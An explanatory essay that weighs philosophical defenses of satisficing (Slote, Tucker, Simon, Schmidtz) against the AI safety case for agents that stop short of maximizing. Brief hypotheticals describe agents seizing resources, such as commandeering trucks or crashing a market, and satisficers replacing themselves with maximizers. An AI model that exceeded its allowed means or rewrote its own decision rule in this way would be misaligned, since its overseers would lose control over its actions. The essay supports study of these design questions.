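# Do philosophical defenses of satisficing justify building satisficing AI systems?

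## What satisficing means and what the question is

To satisfice is to settle for an option that is good enough when a better one may be available. Herbert Simon, an American economist and political scientist, introduced the word in 1956, combining "satisfy" and "suffice", though he had already described the idea in his 1947 book *Administrative Behavior* and in a 1955 article. He was describing people and firms, which rarely have the information or computing power to find the best option. Some philosophers later went further and argued that a person who knows exactly which option is best may still rationally choose a worse one. Some AI safety researchers now propose building machines that satisfice, because a machine that maximizes an imperfect goal may be dangerous.

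These positions are all called satisficing, but they differ in substance, so an argument for one does not automatically support another. Whether the philosophers' arguments give anyone a reason to build a satisficing machine depends on what kind of satisficing the machine would do, and on whether the people who build it or the machine itself is supposed to have the reason.

### Utility, expected utility and the maximizer

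Satisficing departs from a standard theory of rational choice, and the terms of that theory come first. A utility function is a numerical ranking of outcomes by how well they meet an agent's goal. An agent seldom knows for certain which outcome an action will bring, so the theory works with averages. The expected utility of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

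EU(A) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

Here x₁ to xₙ are the possible outcomes of action A, p₁ to pₙ are their probabilities, and u is the utility function. A maximizer always takes the available option with the highest expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* describes the claim that rational agents behave this way as the "slogan" of expected utility theory.

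Suppose a software agent has to order chairs for a hall that seats 100, and its utility function counts the chairs that arrive. Supplier A will certainly deliver 60 chairs. Supplier B will deliver 100 with a probability of 0.9 and otherwise nothing. Supplier C will deliver 100 with a probability of 0.99 and otherwise nothing. Supplier D will deliver 300 with a probability of 0.5 and otherwise nothing. The expected utilities are 60 for A, 90 for B, 99 for C and 150 for D, so a maximizer orders from D. The hall will then have either no chairs or 200 too many, with equal probability. The agent calculated correctly, but its utility function counts chairs, when the people running the hall cared about seating an audience.

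### Three kinds of satisficer

The oldest kind of satisficer searches through options one at a time and takes the first that reaches a threshold set in advance, the level that counts as good enough. A house seller does this by accepting the first offer above a fixed price. Simon called this threshold the aspiration level. In *Satisficing*, a survey of more than sixty years of research, Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022) define satisficing as searching for an alternative that meets an aspiration level, without optimizing. If the chair-buying agent is a search satisficer with a threshold of 80 expected chairs, and it calls the suppliers in alphabetical order, it turns A down, orders from B and never learns what C and D offer. The choice depends on the order of the calls, since the agent would have ordered from D if it had called D first.

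Another way to make an agent settle for enough is to change what it values. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon suggested replacing a fine-grained scale of value with two levels, 1 for satisfactory and 0 for unsatisfactory. AI researchers have a similar idea, the bounded-utility maximizer, whose utility function stops rising once the goal is met. If the chair-buying agent's utility rises with each chair up to 100 and then stays flat, 300 chairs are worth no more than 100. The expected utility of D then drops to 50, and the agent orders from C, whose expected utility is 99.

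The capped agent is still a maximizer, and the cap does not make it stop. Simon combined his two-valued scale with a rule that used no probabilities, which was to look for an action whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory. An agent that maximizes expected utility instead prefers any action that makes success even slightly more probable. If C offered to raise its reliability from 0.99 to 0.999 by commandeering every truck in the county, the capped agent would accept, because its expected utility would rise from 99 to 99.9 and its utility function doesn't include trucks. *Mild optimization*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, an online forum where people often discuss AI safety, makes the point generally. If spending more energy always makes success slightly more probable, an agent whose utility is 1 for success and 0 for failure has a reason to keep spending energy without end.

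The expected-utility satisficer instead puts the limit in its rule for choosing. It accepts any policy (a plan for what to do in each circumstance) whose expected utility reaches the threshold. Simon's article also contains a forerunner of this idea in its reference to linear programming, a method for planning under fixed limits such as a factory's steel supply. A planner can seek the highest possible pay-off, or can require only that the pay-off exceed a set amount and treat that requirement as another limit. In the second case, any plan within the limits is acceptable, and the planner need not find out whether a better one exists.

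With the original utility function and a threshold of 80, the expected-utility satisficer may order from B, C or D. Its rule therefore permits moderate behavior but does not require it, and the satisficer may choose D, exactly as the maximizer does. The LessWrong entry makes the same observation about a threshold of 0.95 for the probability of success, since a policy that succeeds with a probability of 0.99999999 also meets it, however extreme the means.

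| Agent | Rule | Orders from |
|---|---|---|
| Maximizer | Highest expected number of chairs | D |
| Search satisficer, calling in alphabetical order | First supplier with at least 80 expected chairs | B |
| Bounded-utility maximizer | Highest expected utility, with no credit for chairs beyond 100 | C |
| Expected-utility satisficer | Any supplier with at least 80 expected chairs | B, C or D |

The differences are easy to overlook in ordinary human life. In *Satisficing and Maximizing*, a collection he edited, the philosopher Michael Byron describes someone choosing a wine for dinner who sorts wines into satisfactory and unsatisfactory and stops looking at the first satisfactory one. This person uses both a two-level scale of value and a stopping rule, and the two don't conflict. Someone who has found a decent bottle will not go to absurd lengths to make sure of it, because they have limited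 time, get tired and have other interests. A machine has such limits only if its designers build them in, so it matters a good deal which of the rules they write.

### Why designers want agents that stop

The chair count is a proxy objective, a goal that designers give a system but that only approximates what they want. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave an example with higher stakes in an abstract that appears in MIRI's *New paper* (2015). An expected-utility maximizer has to make money on the stock market, and its utility function doesn't penalize a market crash. If causing a crash were the most profitable strategy, the maximizer would cause one.

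A proxy may work well enough as long as the agent chooses among ordinary options. Most ordinary ways of buying more chairs also do more to furnish the hall. But a stronger optimizer considers more options, including strange ones, and picks whichever scores highest on the proxy. Some of the highest-scoring options will score well precisely because they sacrifice something the proxy leaves out. The harder the agent optimizes, the more the outcome depends on where the proxy differs from what the designers want.

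This is why an agent that does a reasonable amount and then stops is appealing. The LessWrong entry calls this mild optimization. In its example, a machine told to paint one car pink should paint the car and not go on to improve "the twentieth decimal place" of its score. The entry also explains why a safeguard written into the goal would not be enough. If designers told a maximizer to keep its side effects small, it would drive the measure of side effects as close to zero as it could, and so could exploit any subtle flaw in that measure, as it could with the rest of the goal. A milder agent would optimize the measure less intensely and be less likely to exploit such a flaw. The entry advises designers to try to make each part of the system safe, and then to design the rest as if that part had a flaw.

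This reasoning assumes that the designers may fail to specify exactly what they want. If they could specify it, with every side effect given its proper weight, an agent that stopped short of the maximum would deliver less of what they wanted. The danger of maximizing a bad proxy is a reason to want an agent that stops, but it does not show that any of the three kinds of satisficer would stop. Both the bounded-utility maximizer and the expected-utility satisficer can end up doing what their designers hoped to prevent.

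### Two justifications, and whose reasons they are

Satisficing can be defended as rational in its own right or as a useful safety constraint on a machine. The first claim is stronger than it sounds under the definition the philosopher Chris Tucker gives in *How to Think About Satisficing*, where an agent truly satisfices only if she aims at the good enough purely for its own sake. Someone who habitually accepts the good enough because the habit will bring her the most good over a lifetime does not qualify, since her final aim is the best. Nor does someone who passes up the best option because it would violate another person's rights. Tucker calls the second case motivated submaximization, in which the agent takes a less good option because some other consideration counts against the better one. He reserves the name radical satisficing for an agent who has no such consideration and takes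 the less good option because she aims only at the good enough.

Tucker thinks that most supposed defenses of satisficing, including Michael Slote's well-known one, support something closer to motivated submaximization. He also argues that the three most prominent objections to radical satisficing fail, and he calls the result a stalemate. If he is right, anyone who justifies a machine's design by appealing to the rationality of radical satisficing is relying on a claim that nobody has yet established.

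The safety argument does not depend on that claim. Designers who accept fewer chairs, or smaller profits, because they distrust the proxy have a reason not to pursue the higher score. Their choice resembles motivated submaximization, and it would make sense even if radical satisficing were irrational. They can have a reason to build an agent that satisfices whether or not the agent itself has a reason to satisfice, just as the owner of a delivery fleet can have a reason to fit speed limiters to trucks that have no reasons of their own. *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs*, a post from the SatisfIA research project, offers a designer's reason of this sort when it presents agents that pursue goals set by constraints as a contribution to AI safety.

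Unlike a truck, which cannot remove its limiter, a sufficiently capable AI agent might be able to rewrite its own code or build another agent to do its work. Its decision rule would govern that choice too. A decision rule is reflectively consistent if an agent that uses it would approve of a successor that uses the same rule, and reflectively stable if the agent would approve only of such successors.

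Yudkowsky points out in *Reflective stability* that the expected-utility satisficer meets the weaker standard but not the stronger one. It will approve of another satisficer, but it may also approve of a maximizer if it expects the maximizer's results to reach the threshold. Handing the chair order to a maximizer would bring 150 expected chairs against a threshold of 80, so the handover is acceptable. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong goes further and argues that satisficers want to become maximizers. A paperclip maximizer, by contrast, will ordinarily build only successors that also maximize paperclips, so it is stable in that respect. Work on agents that preserve their own design has also leaned toward maximizers. The basic positive results that *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches are for agents that maximize expected utility.

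A philosophical defense of satisficing could therefore matter in two ways. It could give designers a reason to build a satisficing agent, although designers who fear a bad proxy already have one. It could also give the agent a reason to keep its satisficing rule when it has the chance to change that rule. The defense is needed more in this second case, because the designers' reasons won't motivate the agent unless it shares them.

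Even a successful defense might fail at this second task. On Slote's view, as Byron presents it, a person who prefers one bottle of wine may choose another satisfactory bottle without being irrational, but she may equally well choose the one she prefers. Permission to stop at good enough leaves maximizing permitted too, so it gives a satisficing agent no reason to refuse to become a maximizer. To give the agent a reason to keep its rule, the defense would have to show that something counts against maximizing from the agent's own point of view. Otherwise, an agent that keeps its rule seems, by its own measure, to give up value for no reason.

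## Slote's refused snack: satisficing as rational in its own right

Slote defended satisficing in a 1984 symposium with Philip Pettit, who argued against him. Slote (1985) added new examples and answered Pettit's objection in *Moderation, Rationality, and Virtue*, a pair of lectures he gave at Stanford University. He challenged an assumption shared by the utilitarian Henry Sidgwick and the anti-utilitarian John Rawls, that a person who has only her own welfare to consider is irrational unless she seeks her own greatest good. Even some critics of maximizing had not challenged it. Amartya Sen and Charles Fried had suggested that a rational person may accept less total satisfaction over a lifetime to spread it more evenly, but on their view the more even life is the better one, so she still chooses what is best for her. Slote wanted to show that she could rationally choose what she knew was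 worse for her.

### The seller, the snack and the wish

Slote's first case comes from economics. A man who is moving away asks what he considers a good price for his house, judging by what he paid, what similar houses fetch and what houses cost where he is going. He could ask for more, but he is content with a good price. Slote rules out the usual explanations for this. The man isn't afraid that the house will stay unsold, he doesn't think a higher price would be too much trouble to get, and he isn't so rich that extra money means nothing to him.

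The seller, however, has only declined to try for more, without turning anything down, and economists already accepted that this could be rational. Slote quotes Simon writing that a firm with several known alternatives at or above its aspiration level will choose the best of them. On that view, a satisficer may stop looking early, but he takes the higher of two offers once he has both.

Slote's snack example goes further. In mid-afternoon, a worker who had a good lunch is neither hungry nor full. Next to his desk is a refrigerator that his employer keeps stocked with free candy bars and soft drinks. He knows he would enjoy one, and he isn't on a diet, saving his appetite for dinner or too busy to get up. He still doesn't take one, because he is fine as he is. He passes up a better option that he knows about and could have at once, with no search costs to save and nothing left to find out.

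Slote calls this disposition moderation and distinguishes it from Epicureanism and asceticism. The Epicureans recommended modest desires as a way to get more pleasure overall, but the worker's restraint serves no further purpose. Unlike an ascetic, who keeps satisfactions to a minimum, the worker wants to be satisfied and wants more rather than less up to a point, though he has no desire to go beyond it.

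A critic could reply that the worker simply doesn't regard the snack as a good thing at the time, so he gives up nothing by refusing it. Slote thinks a candy bar is too trivial to settle the matter, so he gives an example with more at stake. The hero of a fairy tale gets a single wish and asks for enough money to keep himself and his family comfortable for life. The hero admits that a larger sum would make him better off, but he keeps to his request when the wish-granter asks whether he is sure he wouldn't like more. Readers don't usually think him irrational, and such tales, though full of lessons about human folly, don't generally present his choice as foolish.

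The hero may fear offending the wish-granter or suspect that great wealth would corrupt him. In that case, he is still seeking what is best for himself, on a fuller view of what is good for him. Slote agrees that some wishers may have such motives, but he sees no reason to insist that all of them do. He compares this insistence to psychological egoism, the theory that people who appear to sacrifice themselves for others are always serving themselves. Somebody might one day prove that theory, but until then, Slote thinks, philosophers should take both altruism and moderation at face value.

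Slote uses the comparison again to answer the claim that the hero must be maximizing after all, because he satisfies his own preference for a modest sum. By that reasoning, a person who dies to save others is pursuing her own greatest good, since dying is what she most prefers. What a person wants can differ from what is good for her, and Slote's whole case depends on that difference.

Slote permits less than his examples suggest. The philosophers Alan Donagan and Jonathan Glover thought his view implied that a moderate seller might turn down a firm offer of $90,000 and accept one of $80,000, if $80,000 was a good price. Slote denied this. Holding out for a higher price can be "grubbing", but accepting one already offered is not, and a real seller can never be sure that he won't need the extra $10,000. The fairy tale removes that doubt by stipulation. Slote does allow the seller to give up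 an expected gain. In one version, a buyer makes a firm bid and believes that the seller is out of town for three or four days. The seller would lose nothing by waiting and might get a better offer, but he accepts at once, and Slote finds nothing irrational in this.

### Pettit's question

Pettit granted that the moderate person has a reason for choosing what she does, because it is good enough. But he asked what reason she has to choose it over something she ranks higher. If she wants moderate wealth because wealth is good for her, great wealth would be even better. Pettit concluded that she has no reason for her preference and that her choice is irrational.

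Slote first replies that a rational choice doesn't always need such a reason. The donkey in the puzzle of Buridan's ass starves between two equal bales of hay because it has no reason to prefer either. Slote had read that Arthur Balfour, the British statesman, once spent twenty minutes looking for a reason to take the left staircase up to a party rather than the right. A sensible person just picks one. These examples show that people may choose between equal options without a reason. Pettit can accept that and keep his objection, because moderate wealth and great wealth are not equal, as the wisher himself admits.

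In his second and more substantial reply, Slote says the moderate person does have a reason to prefer less, which is that great wealth is much more than she needs. A maximizer won't be moved by this reason, just as an egoist won't be moved by reasons to help others, but Slote doesn't think that makes either reason an illusion. To show that lack of need can be a reason by itself, he describes a person who may take one or two free copies of the morning paper. Taking the second copy wouldn't deprive anyone else, and it would be no trouble to carry. Many people would still take only one, because they have no use for two.

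A maximizer could accept this and say that lack of need only breaks ties. The person with two newspapers is no better off than the person with one, so the example doesn't show that lack of need can ever outweigh a real gain. Slote replies that lack of need is like equality, which Sidgwick let decide between two acts only when they produced equal happiness. Slote thinks this is an unstable compromise, because either equality matters in itself and should sometimes outweigh happiness, or it doesn't matter at all. The comparison makes the tie-breaking view look arbitrary, but it doesn't establish how much weight lack of need has. Slote relies on the reader's agreement that the worker and the wisher have chosen sensibly to establish that.

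Slote gives another reason for moderation, which is being satisfied with the way things are. A nervous new hotel employee offers a guest a fresh copy of the newspaper she is already reading, in exchange for the one she has. She says no, because she is doing fine with her own copy. She does need a newspaper, so lack of need can't be her reason. The worker who leaves the snack alone has both reasons, since he doesn't need it and he is satisfied as he is.

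Slote also has to explain why the moderate person isn't weak-willed. Donald Davidson defined weakness of will, roughly, as intentionally doing one thing while believing that another available action would be better. Slote replies that the moderate person has chosen a worse result without performing a worse act. She would be better off with great wealth, but she doesn't think she ought to have chosen it, and she stands by what she did.

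*We Are Optimizers*, a manuscript that criticizes defenses of satisficing, objects that Slote makes rationality too easy. If a reason counts for anyone whose outlook gives it weight, the satisficer is rational only in the sense that everybody is. Someone going blind from overwork who cares only about getting as rich as possible would be rational too. The objection has some force, because Slote says that reasons can be relative to a person's concerns, world view or habits. He could answer that most people, whatever their temperament, recognize lack of need as a reason, as the newspaper example was supposed to show.

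### Four motives for taking less

In answering Pettit, Slote concedes that his moderate agent has a standing reason to choose what is best for her; "non-need" works against that reason. This is why Tucker places him closer to motivated submaximization than to radical satisficing.

Tucker considers only what he calls transparent situations, in which a person knows all her options and how they rank, to set ignorance aside. He lists four familiar motives for taking less than the best in such situations. There may be no best option, as when a genie offers any level of well-being and there is always a higher one. Special ties may lead her to choose what is best for her family over what would do the most good overall. Two goods may have no common measure, so she accepts less of one to get as much as possible of the other. Or the best outcome may require her to violate someone's rights.

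In all four cases the person may still want as much of the good as she can get, but something else stops her. Tucker argues that none of these motives supports radical satisficing. A mother who puts her family first has no reason to want only a moderate amount of welfare for the rest of the world. A rule against torture may oblige people to accept less overall welfare, but they accept it for the sake of the rule.

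Slote's examples don't settle the question either. Even if everyone agrees that the worker may leave the snack, his reason could be that he doesn't need it, which is motivated submaximization, or that he aims only at having enough, which is radical satisficing. Tucker concludes that the example supports the claim that one or the other can be appropriate, but doesn't show which.

### Reasons that justify without requiring

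Tucker gives Pettit's worry a more exact form under the name of the Insufficient Reason Objection. It has two premises:

- **Sufficiency:** whenever one option is better than a good enough alternative, we have some reason to choose the better one.
- **Necessity:** when a person has a reason to choose one option over another, she may appropriately choose the other only if she has a countervailing consideration.

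A radical satisficer passes up a better option and by definition has no countervailing consideration. If both premises are true, radical satisficing is never appropriate.

Tucker accepts Sufficiency but rejects Necessity. He distinguishes two kinds of strength a reason can have. A reason has requiring strength if ignoring it would be a mistake unless something else outweighed it. The great pain an operation would cause has requiring strength, so a patient should refuse the operation unless, say, it would save her life. A reason has justifying strength if it makes a choice acceptable unless something else rules that choice out. The pleasure of a snack justifies eating it, unless eating it would leave a hungry child with nothing. Tucker proposes that some reasons have only justifying strength, so a person can ignore them without making a mistake.

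Such reasons would not be enough to vindicate the radical satisficer. A person's own projects might give her a reason that only justifies, and if she pursued them even when doing so did less general good, she would still be a motivated submaximizer. Tucker therefore adds a principle he calls Asymmetry. If an alternative is not good enough, the fact that another option is better both justifies and requires choosing the better one, but if the alternative is good enough, that fact only justifies the choice. For the purposes of his paper, an option is good enough if the person would be well off, or flourish, with it. The good would then require people to bring their lives up to that level and allow, but not require, them to go higher.

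If Asymmetry expresses what satisficers believe, then Necessity denies their view, and an objection that takes Necessity for granted assumes what it has to prove. Tucker complains that critics hardly ever defend Necessity. The best defense he has found in the literature on satisficing is Shelly Kagan's remark that it is hard to imagine or understand a reason that justifies an act without requiring it.

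Ben Bradley, another critic, says that a person who satisfices does something worse for no reason. Tucker replies with an example in which someone can have a life containing 9 million units of well-being or a life containing one unit more, and chooses the 9 million. Nine million units are an excellent reason to choose a life that contains them, and a reason that justifies choosing one option also justifies leaving the others. So the person has a reason for passing up the best life. The case is unusual because the same 9 million units are also a reason to choose the better life, which contains all of them. The person's reason doesn't count against the better life, and it isn't independent of the reason for choosing that life, so Tucker doesn't class it as a countervailing consideration.

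This doesn't give Pettit what he asked for, because a reason that supports both lives cannot be a reason to prefer the smaller one. Tucker's position has to be that she can do without such a reason, which brings the argument back to Necessity.

Tucker also addresses the complaint that a satisficer frustrates her own ends by choosing inferior means to them. Whether she does depends on what her ends are. Taking 9 million units when she could have one more is incoherent if her ultimate aim is the best possible life, but it achieves her aim if that aim is a life with at least 9 million. Taking the extra unit would also achieve the second aim.

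Tucker says he is sympathetic to radical satisficing but leaves a positive argument for it to another occasion. So although the objections have been answered, his stalemate remains.

### The dispute since 2017

Tucker, in *Parity, moral options, and the weights of reasons*, has since argued for the distinction on other grounds. He argues that the simple view that a reason has a single weight leads to at least two paradoxes. In his view, resolving both requires accepting that reasons have at least two weights, such as a justifying weight and a requiring weight, which are not always equal. The best alternative resolves only one. Tucker (2025) builds a general framework for ethics on this idea in *The Weight of Reasons*. If he is right, one obstacle to radical satisficing is gone. But someone could accept both kinds of weight and still reject Asymmetry's further claim that the goodness of a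 better option stops requiring anything once a threshold is reached.

Selim Berker's *A Reason Itself Neither Requires nor Permits* rejects the distinction. Berker argues that one cannot define a reason's weight by the conditions under which an action is required or permitted overall, and that theories combining the two kinds of weight lead to wildly implausible verdicts about particular cases. His target is the distinction in general, but Tucker's defense of satisficing depends on it. If Berker is right, Asymmetry fails as Tucker states it. Necessity would not follow automatically, because Berker allows that reasons may combine in complicated ways, one of which might allow a person to take less than the best.

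*We Are Optimizers* imagines a seller called Moe who has five firm offers for his house, each 20 percent higher than the one before. He knows all five, he loses nothing by waiting, and only the price matters to him. If Moe takes the fourth offer, either his choice is a brute fact about him or the offer has some extra value, such as friendship with the buyer. The extra value justifies the choice only if it makes up the whole difference in price, and then the fourth offer is no longer worse. *We Are Optimizers* concludes that a satisficing choice is either unjustified or not really satisficing.

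This argument works well against a defender who keeps adding values until the smaller option is better overall. It works less well against Tucker, who doesn't think the reason for the smaller option has to make up for the lost value. The manuscript concedes that one popular argument against satisficing, which equates a better price with a better reason, assumes that satisficing is irrational.

The manuscript also shows how easily an example of satisficing can be reinterpreted as maximizing. The philosopher Patricia Greenspan describes staying on the Italian Riviera when she could have gone on to Rome, where she would have been happier. Suppose that seven days of holiday remain and that the journey takes one of them. If a day on the Riviera is worth 10 units, a day in Rome is worth 12 and the trouble of moving takes away 2, then staying is worth 7 × 10 = 70 units and going is worth 6 × 12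 − 2 = 70, so a maximizer could stay. These numbers are invented and don't show that Greenspan was maximizing, but they illustrate why an observer can't tell from her behavior alone.

### A permission to take less

Slote insists that optimizers are rational, but he finds them unattractive, as he thinks a rational egoist can be. A person who tries to get the most out of every situation has to compare and plan so much that she loses spontaneity, and she looks needy and grasping to other people. The moderate person seems more self-sufficient. For these reasons, Slote regards moderation as a minor virtue and the habit of optimizing as an unfortunate trait.

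Tucker's principle, too, rationally permits people to stop at enough but does not require it. Under Asymmetry, the goodness of the better option always justifies choosing it, so a person who takes the extra unit of well-being makes no mistake.

### Aims and settings

With a threshold of 80 expected chairs, the expected-utility satisficer that furnishes the hall can seem to refuse a snack. It can work out that supplier D offers 150 expected chairs and still order from B, which offers 90. We know the rule it follows because its designers wrote it, but the same code could fit two descriptions. The agent may aim to have at least 80 expected chairs and nothing more. Or it may aim at chairs, with 80 being only the level at which somebody told it to accept an option. Tucker's definition of a satisficer fits only the first description.

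The threshold could be more than a mere setting even though designers put it there. Slote says that people also have to be taught moderation. In his simplified picture, parents first tell a greedy child that cake will spoil her dinner, and later she comes to be content with enough for its own sake. The disposition is hers even though she got it from other people.

A better test is whether the agent's own situation makes the threshold the right one. Slote's moderate person has a sense of when she has enough, and it varies with her circumstances. Someone content with far too little isn't moderate, and neither is someone who will settle only for a great deal. Tucker likewise ties good enough to the person's being well off. The chair-buying agent has no comparable standard. It isn't well off with 80 expected chairs and badly off with 79. If a designer changed the number to 140, the agent would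 accept only D, but nothing in its own situation would explain why 90 was no longer enough. The hall does need 100 chairs, but that need belongs to the people who will sit on them, so it gives a designer, rather than the agent, a reason to set a limit.

Thomas Hurka argues in *Satisficing and Substantive Values* (2014) that a principle can be plausible for some values and not for others. He finds satisficing at a fixed level very attractive for subjective values such as happiness, where Slote's snack is a good example, but not for goods such as developing one's talents. The snack example is persuasive largely because the worker is already content. The number of chairs or amount of profit a machine pursues is not a state of contentment in the machine, so an intuition about contented people is poor evidence about when the machine should stop.

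Slote's gap between what a person wants and what is good for her is also hard to reproduce, because a standard utility function both ranks the outcomes and drives the choice. When the bounded-utility maximizer passes up 300 chairs, it doesn't rank them as better than what it chose, so it resembles a worker who doesn't regard the snack as a good thing. The expected-utility satisficer can choose an option it ranks below another, but it has only a numerical threshold where Slote's wisher has a modest desire. Slote's defense against the charge of weak will is also hard to apply to it, because that defense depends on judging an act separately from its results, and expected utility measures an act entirely by its possible results.

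Designers could try to give a machine something like the wisher's reluctance by making excess chairs count against an order. The agent would then have a reason against taking more, so its restraint would be motivated submaximization. If the designers put the penalty inside the utility function, the agent is a maximizer with a different goal. Neither design depends on radical satisficing being rational.

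Even if we accept Slote's permission to refuse more, a machine would seldom be in the wisher's position. The wisher can safely refuse more because the story guarantees that he will never need it. A machine that is uncertain whether today's 80 expected chairs will still be enough tomorrow is more like the house seller, whom Slote allows to take the firm $90,000. An agent that compares only expected utilities would also have trouble applying Slote's view, since he treats a better offer that has been made differently from one that is merely expected.

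Slote's advice on how to judge a maximizer is the part of the lectures closest to the designers' situation. He says one should step outside the maximizer's own point of view, from which anything less than the best looks absurd, and ask how the trait appears to other people. Designers are in that outside position. But Slote's complaints about the maximizer concern human character, and the people who run the hall are worried that their purchasing software might order 300 chairs, not that it lacks spontaneity.

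## Simon's house seller: satisficing under limits and open-ended aims

Slote's seller takes less than he might get because he is content with a good price, whereas the seller in Simon's 1955 article accepts a good offer because he doesn't know what the next one will be. Simon's reason suits a machine better, which can be short of information and computing time even if it can't be content. But a maximizer can accept the same reason, so that reason may not justify satisficing as a rival to maximizing.

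### Offers that arrive one at a time

Simon imagines a seller who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price for his house. One objection is that $16,000 and $25,000 would then both be satisfactory, although any rational seller would prefer $25,000. Simon replies that the seller may have to accept or reject each offer before he receives the next. Each day he sets a new acceptance price. He takes the highest offer that exceeds it, or keeps the house if none does.

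Under this rule, the seller may miss better offers that he hasn't yet found, but he never refuses a better offer that he already holds. Simon's later remark about firms, which Slote quotes, is consistent with this, because the firm also gives up only what it hasn't yet found.

The acceptance price also changes with experience. It rises when satisfactory offers are easy to find and falls when they are scarce, so the seller will eventually find a buyer. Simon expects a real seller to start high, watch the offers and adjust, "without ever making probability calculations".

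In an appendix, Simon shows how a seller who knows the probability of each offer on each day can calculate the acceptance prices that maximize his expected sale price. Each day's acceptance price should equal what he can expect to get if he doesn't sell that day and chooses well afterwards. Suppose one offer arrives each day, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100, and he must sell by a fixed date. On the last day he takes whatever comes, which is 50 on average. On the second-to-last day he should therefore accept only an offer above 50. This raises his expected sale price to 62.5, which becomes his acceptance price for the third-to-last day. Simon doubts that people can usually make this calculation, because it requires almost complete information about future offers.

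### A threshold that follows from maximizing

Mathematicians often study a version of the problem in which the seller pays for each offer. Bruss and Ferguson, in *Multiple Buying or Selling with Vector Offers*, extend it to the sale of several houses. Offers come independently from a known distribution, and the seller pays a fixed amount for each round of offers.

Suppose again that each offer is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100, but there is no deadline and each offer costs c to obtain. A maximizer who has an offer of r must decide whether to pay for another. The next offer will beat r with a probability of (100 − r)/100, and when it does, it will beat r by (100 − r)/2 on average. The expected gain from one more offer is the product of the two. She should accept the first offer above the r at which this gain equals the cost:

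(100 − r)²/200 = c

The right threshold r is 80 when the cost c is 2, and 98 when c is 0.02. The table compares what happens when a seller uses the right threshold for each cost with what happens when the seller uses the threshold for the other cost.

| Cost per offer | Threshold | Average number of offers | Average price | Average price minus costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80 | 5 | 90 | 80 |
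| 2 | 98 | 50 | 99 | −1 |
| 0.02 | 98 | 50 | 99 | 98 |
| 0.02 | 80 | 5 | 90 | 89.9 |

When offers cost 2 each, the maximizer behaves exactly like a search satisficer with a threshold of 80. If the cost drops to 0.02, the maximizer raises her threshold to 98, and a satisficer who keeps a threshold of 80 ends up with 8.1 less than she does on average.

More realistic models also derive thresholds from maximizing. In *The Home Selling Problem*, a homeowner wants the highest price after transaction costs. Her best strategy is to set a list price, reconsider it each week, and follow a sequence of reservation prices, the lowest offers she should accept. A maximizer may not need to know the distribution of offers in advance. *Optimal Strategies for Selling an Asset* investigates when the main results still hold for a seller who learns about the distribution from the offers she receives.

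Developers of language models face a similar choice. They can get a better answer through best-of-N sampling, in which a model generates a fixed number of answers and a scoring system picks the best. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025) treats each answer as a box that takes computation to open and contains a random reward. Its algorithm learns when to stop without knowing the distribution of rewards beforehand. In experiments on two datasets, it performed as well as best-of-N while generating 15 to 35 percent fewer answers on average. The algorithm uses its stopping thresholds to pursue a high score with less computation.

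### When computing gets cheaper

Simon's argument supports giving thresholds to machines with limited resources, as he said in his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978). The lecture described two ways to make a hard problem manageable. A planner can simplify the problem until the best solution becomes computable, or look for a good enough solution with a reasonable amount of computation. The second approach lets the planner keep more real-world features in the model. This should interest AI designers, because the best plan in a simplified model may do badly in the real world.

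But the case for a low threshold weakens as computation gets cheaper. In the house example, r approaches 100 as c approaches zero. A seller who satisfices only because getting offers is expensive also has a reason to reduce that cost. Cutting it from 2 to 0.02 raises her expected return from 80 to 98, so she should be willing to pay up to 18 for the reduction, and she would then raise her threshold. By the same reasoning, a machine that stops early only because computing is expensive has a reason to acquire more computing power. The argument therefore gives the least support for restraint in the most capable machines, which designers most want to restrain.

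Some problems will remain too large for any machine to search completely. Simon estimated that the next sixteen moves of a chess game, eight by each player, could be played in about 10²⁴ legal ways. He needed to examine fewer than 100 of these sequences when he looked for moves that led to clearly winning positions. A computer that checked a billion sequences a second would take more than 30 million years to check all 10²⁴. On Simon's estimate, each further pair of moves multiplies the number by about a thousand, so a computer a thousand times faster could look only one move further ahead for each player in the same time.

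Machines will therefore keep using shortcuts, but shortcuts don't make their aims modest. A chess program that can't calculate the best move can still play the strongest move it finds. The difficulty of the problem limits how well the program maximizes, but it isn't a reason for the program to play a weaker one.

### Two offers on the table

Schmidtz (1992), in *Rationality within Reason*, gives a fuller account of when it is rational to stop at good enough. He distinguishes a local optimum, where one part of life goes as well as possible, from a global optimum, where life as a whole does. House hunting uses time and energy that a person could spend on other things, so someone who takes the first satisfactory house may have a better life overall, even if a longer search would have found a better house. Schmidtz mentions the philosopher Jay Rosenberg, who listed the features he wanted and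 resolved to take the first house that had at least 85 percent of them. The first house he saw scored 85 percent, so he bought it.

Schmidtz thinks satisficing makes the most sense when little is at stake, as in choosing a toothpaste. It also makes more sense the better a person knows what she is looking for. But someone who already knows her options well has more reason to compare them and take the best.

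Schmidtz gives satisficing only instrumental value. Suppose a seller receives offers of $200,000 and $210,000 at the same time and prefers the larger one. She can't justify taking $200,000 by saying that it is satisfactory, because $210,000 is satisfactory too. For Schmidtz, a choice is rational only if the person doesn't recognize clearly better reasons for choosing something else. He thinks Slote's version of the house sale seems reasonable because turning down a good offer is risky in real life, so Slote can't stipulate that there is no risk and still rely on the intuition.

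The chair-buying agent has no other aims for its search to interfere with. Its designers could give it a reason to stop early by assigning it other jobs or penalizing it for computing time. But if it already has the terms of all four suppliers, it saves nothing by ignoring one of them. Its utility function ranks the 150 expected chairs from D above the 90 from B, so Schmidtz's condition would rule out ordering from B. An informed agent that followed his defense of satisficing would therefore place the order its designers wanted to prevent.

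### Thinking about how much to think

Someone who wants to stop searching at the best moment has to work out when that is, which also takes time and information. Schmidtz points out that looking for the optimal moment to stop looking for toothpaste can be as much a waste of time as looking for the optimal toothpaste. Thorstad's *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality* (2022) describes the regress this seems to start. Someone deciding how much to save for retirement may first choose a way of deliberating about it. Before that, she may consider how to choose a way of deliberating, and so on without end. Each step uses resources, so a full account of her problem seems to need to include every step.

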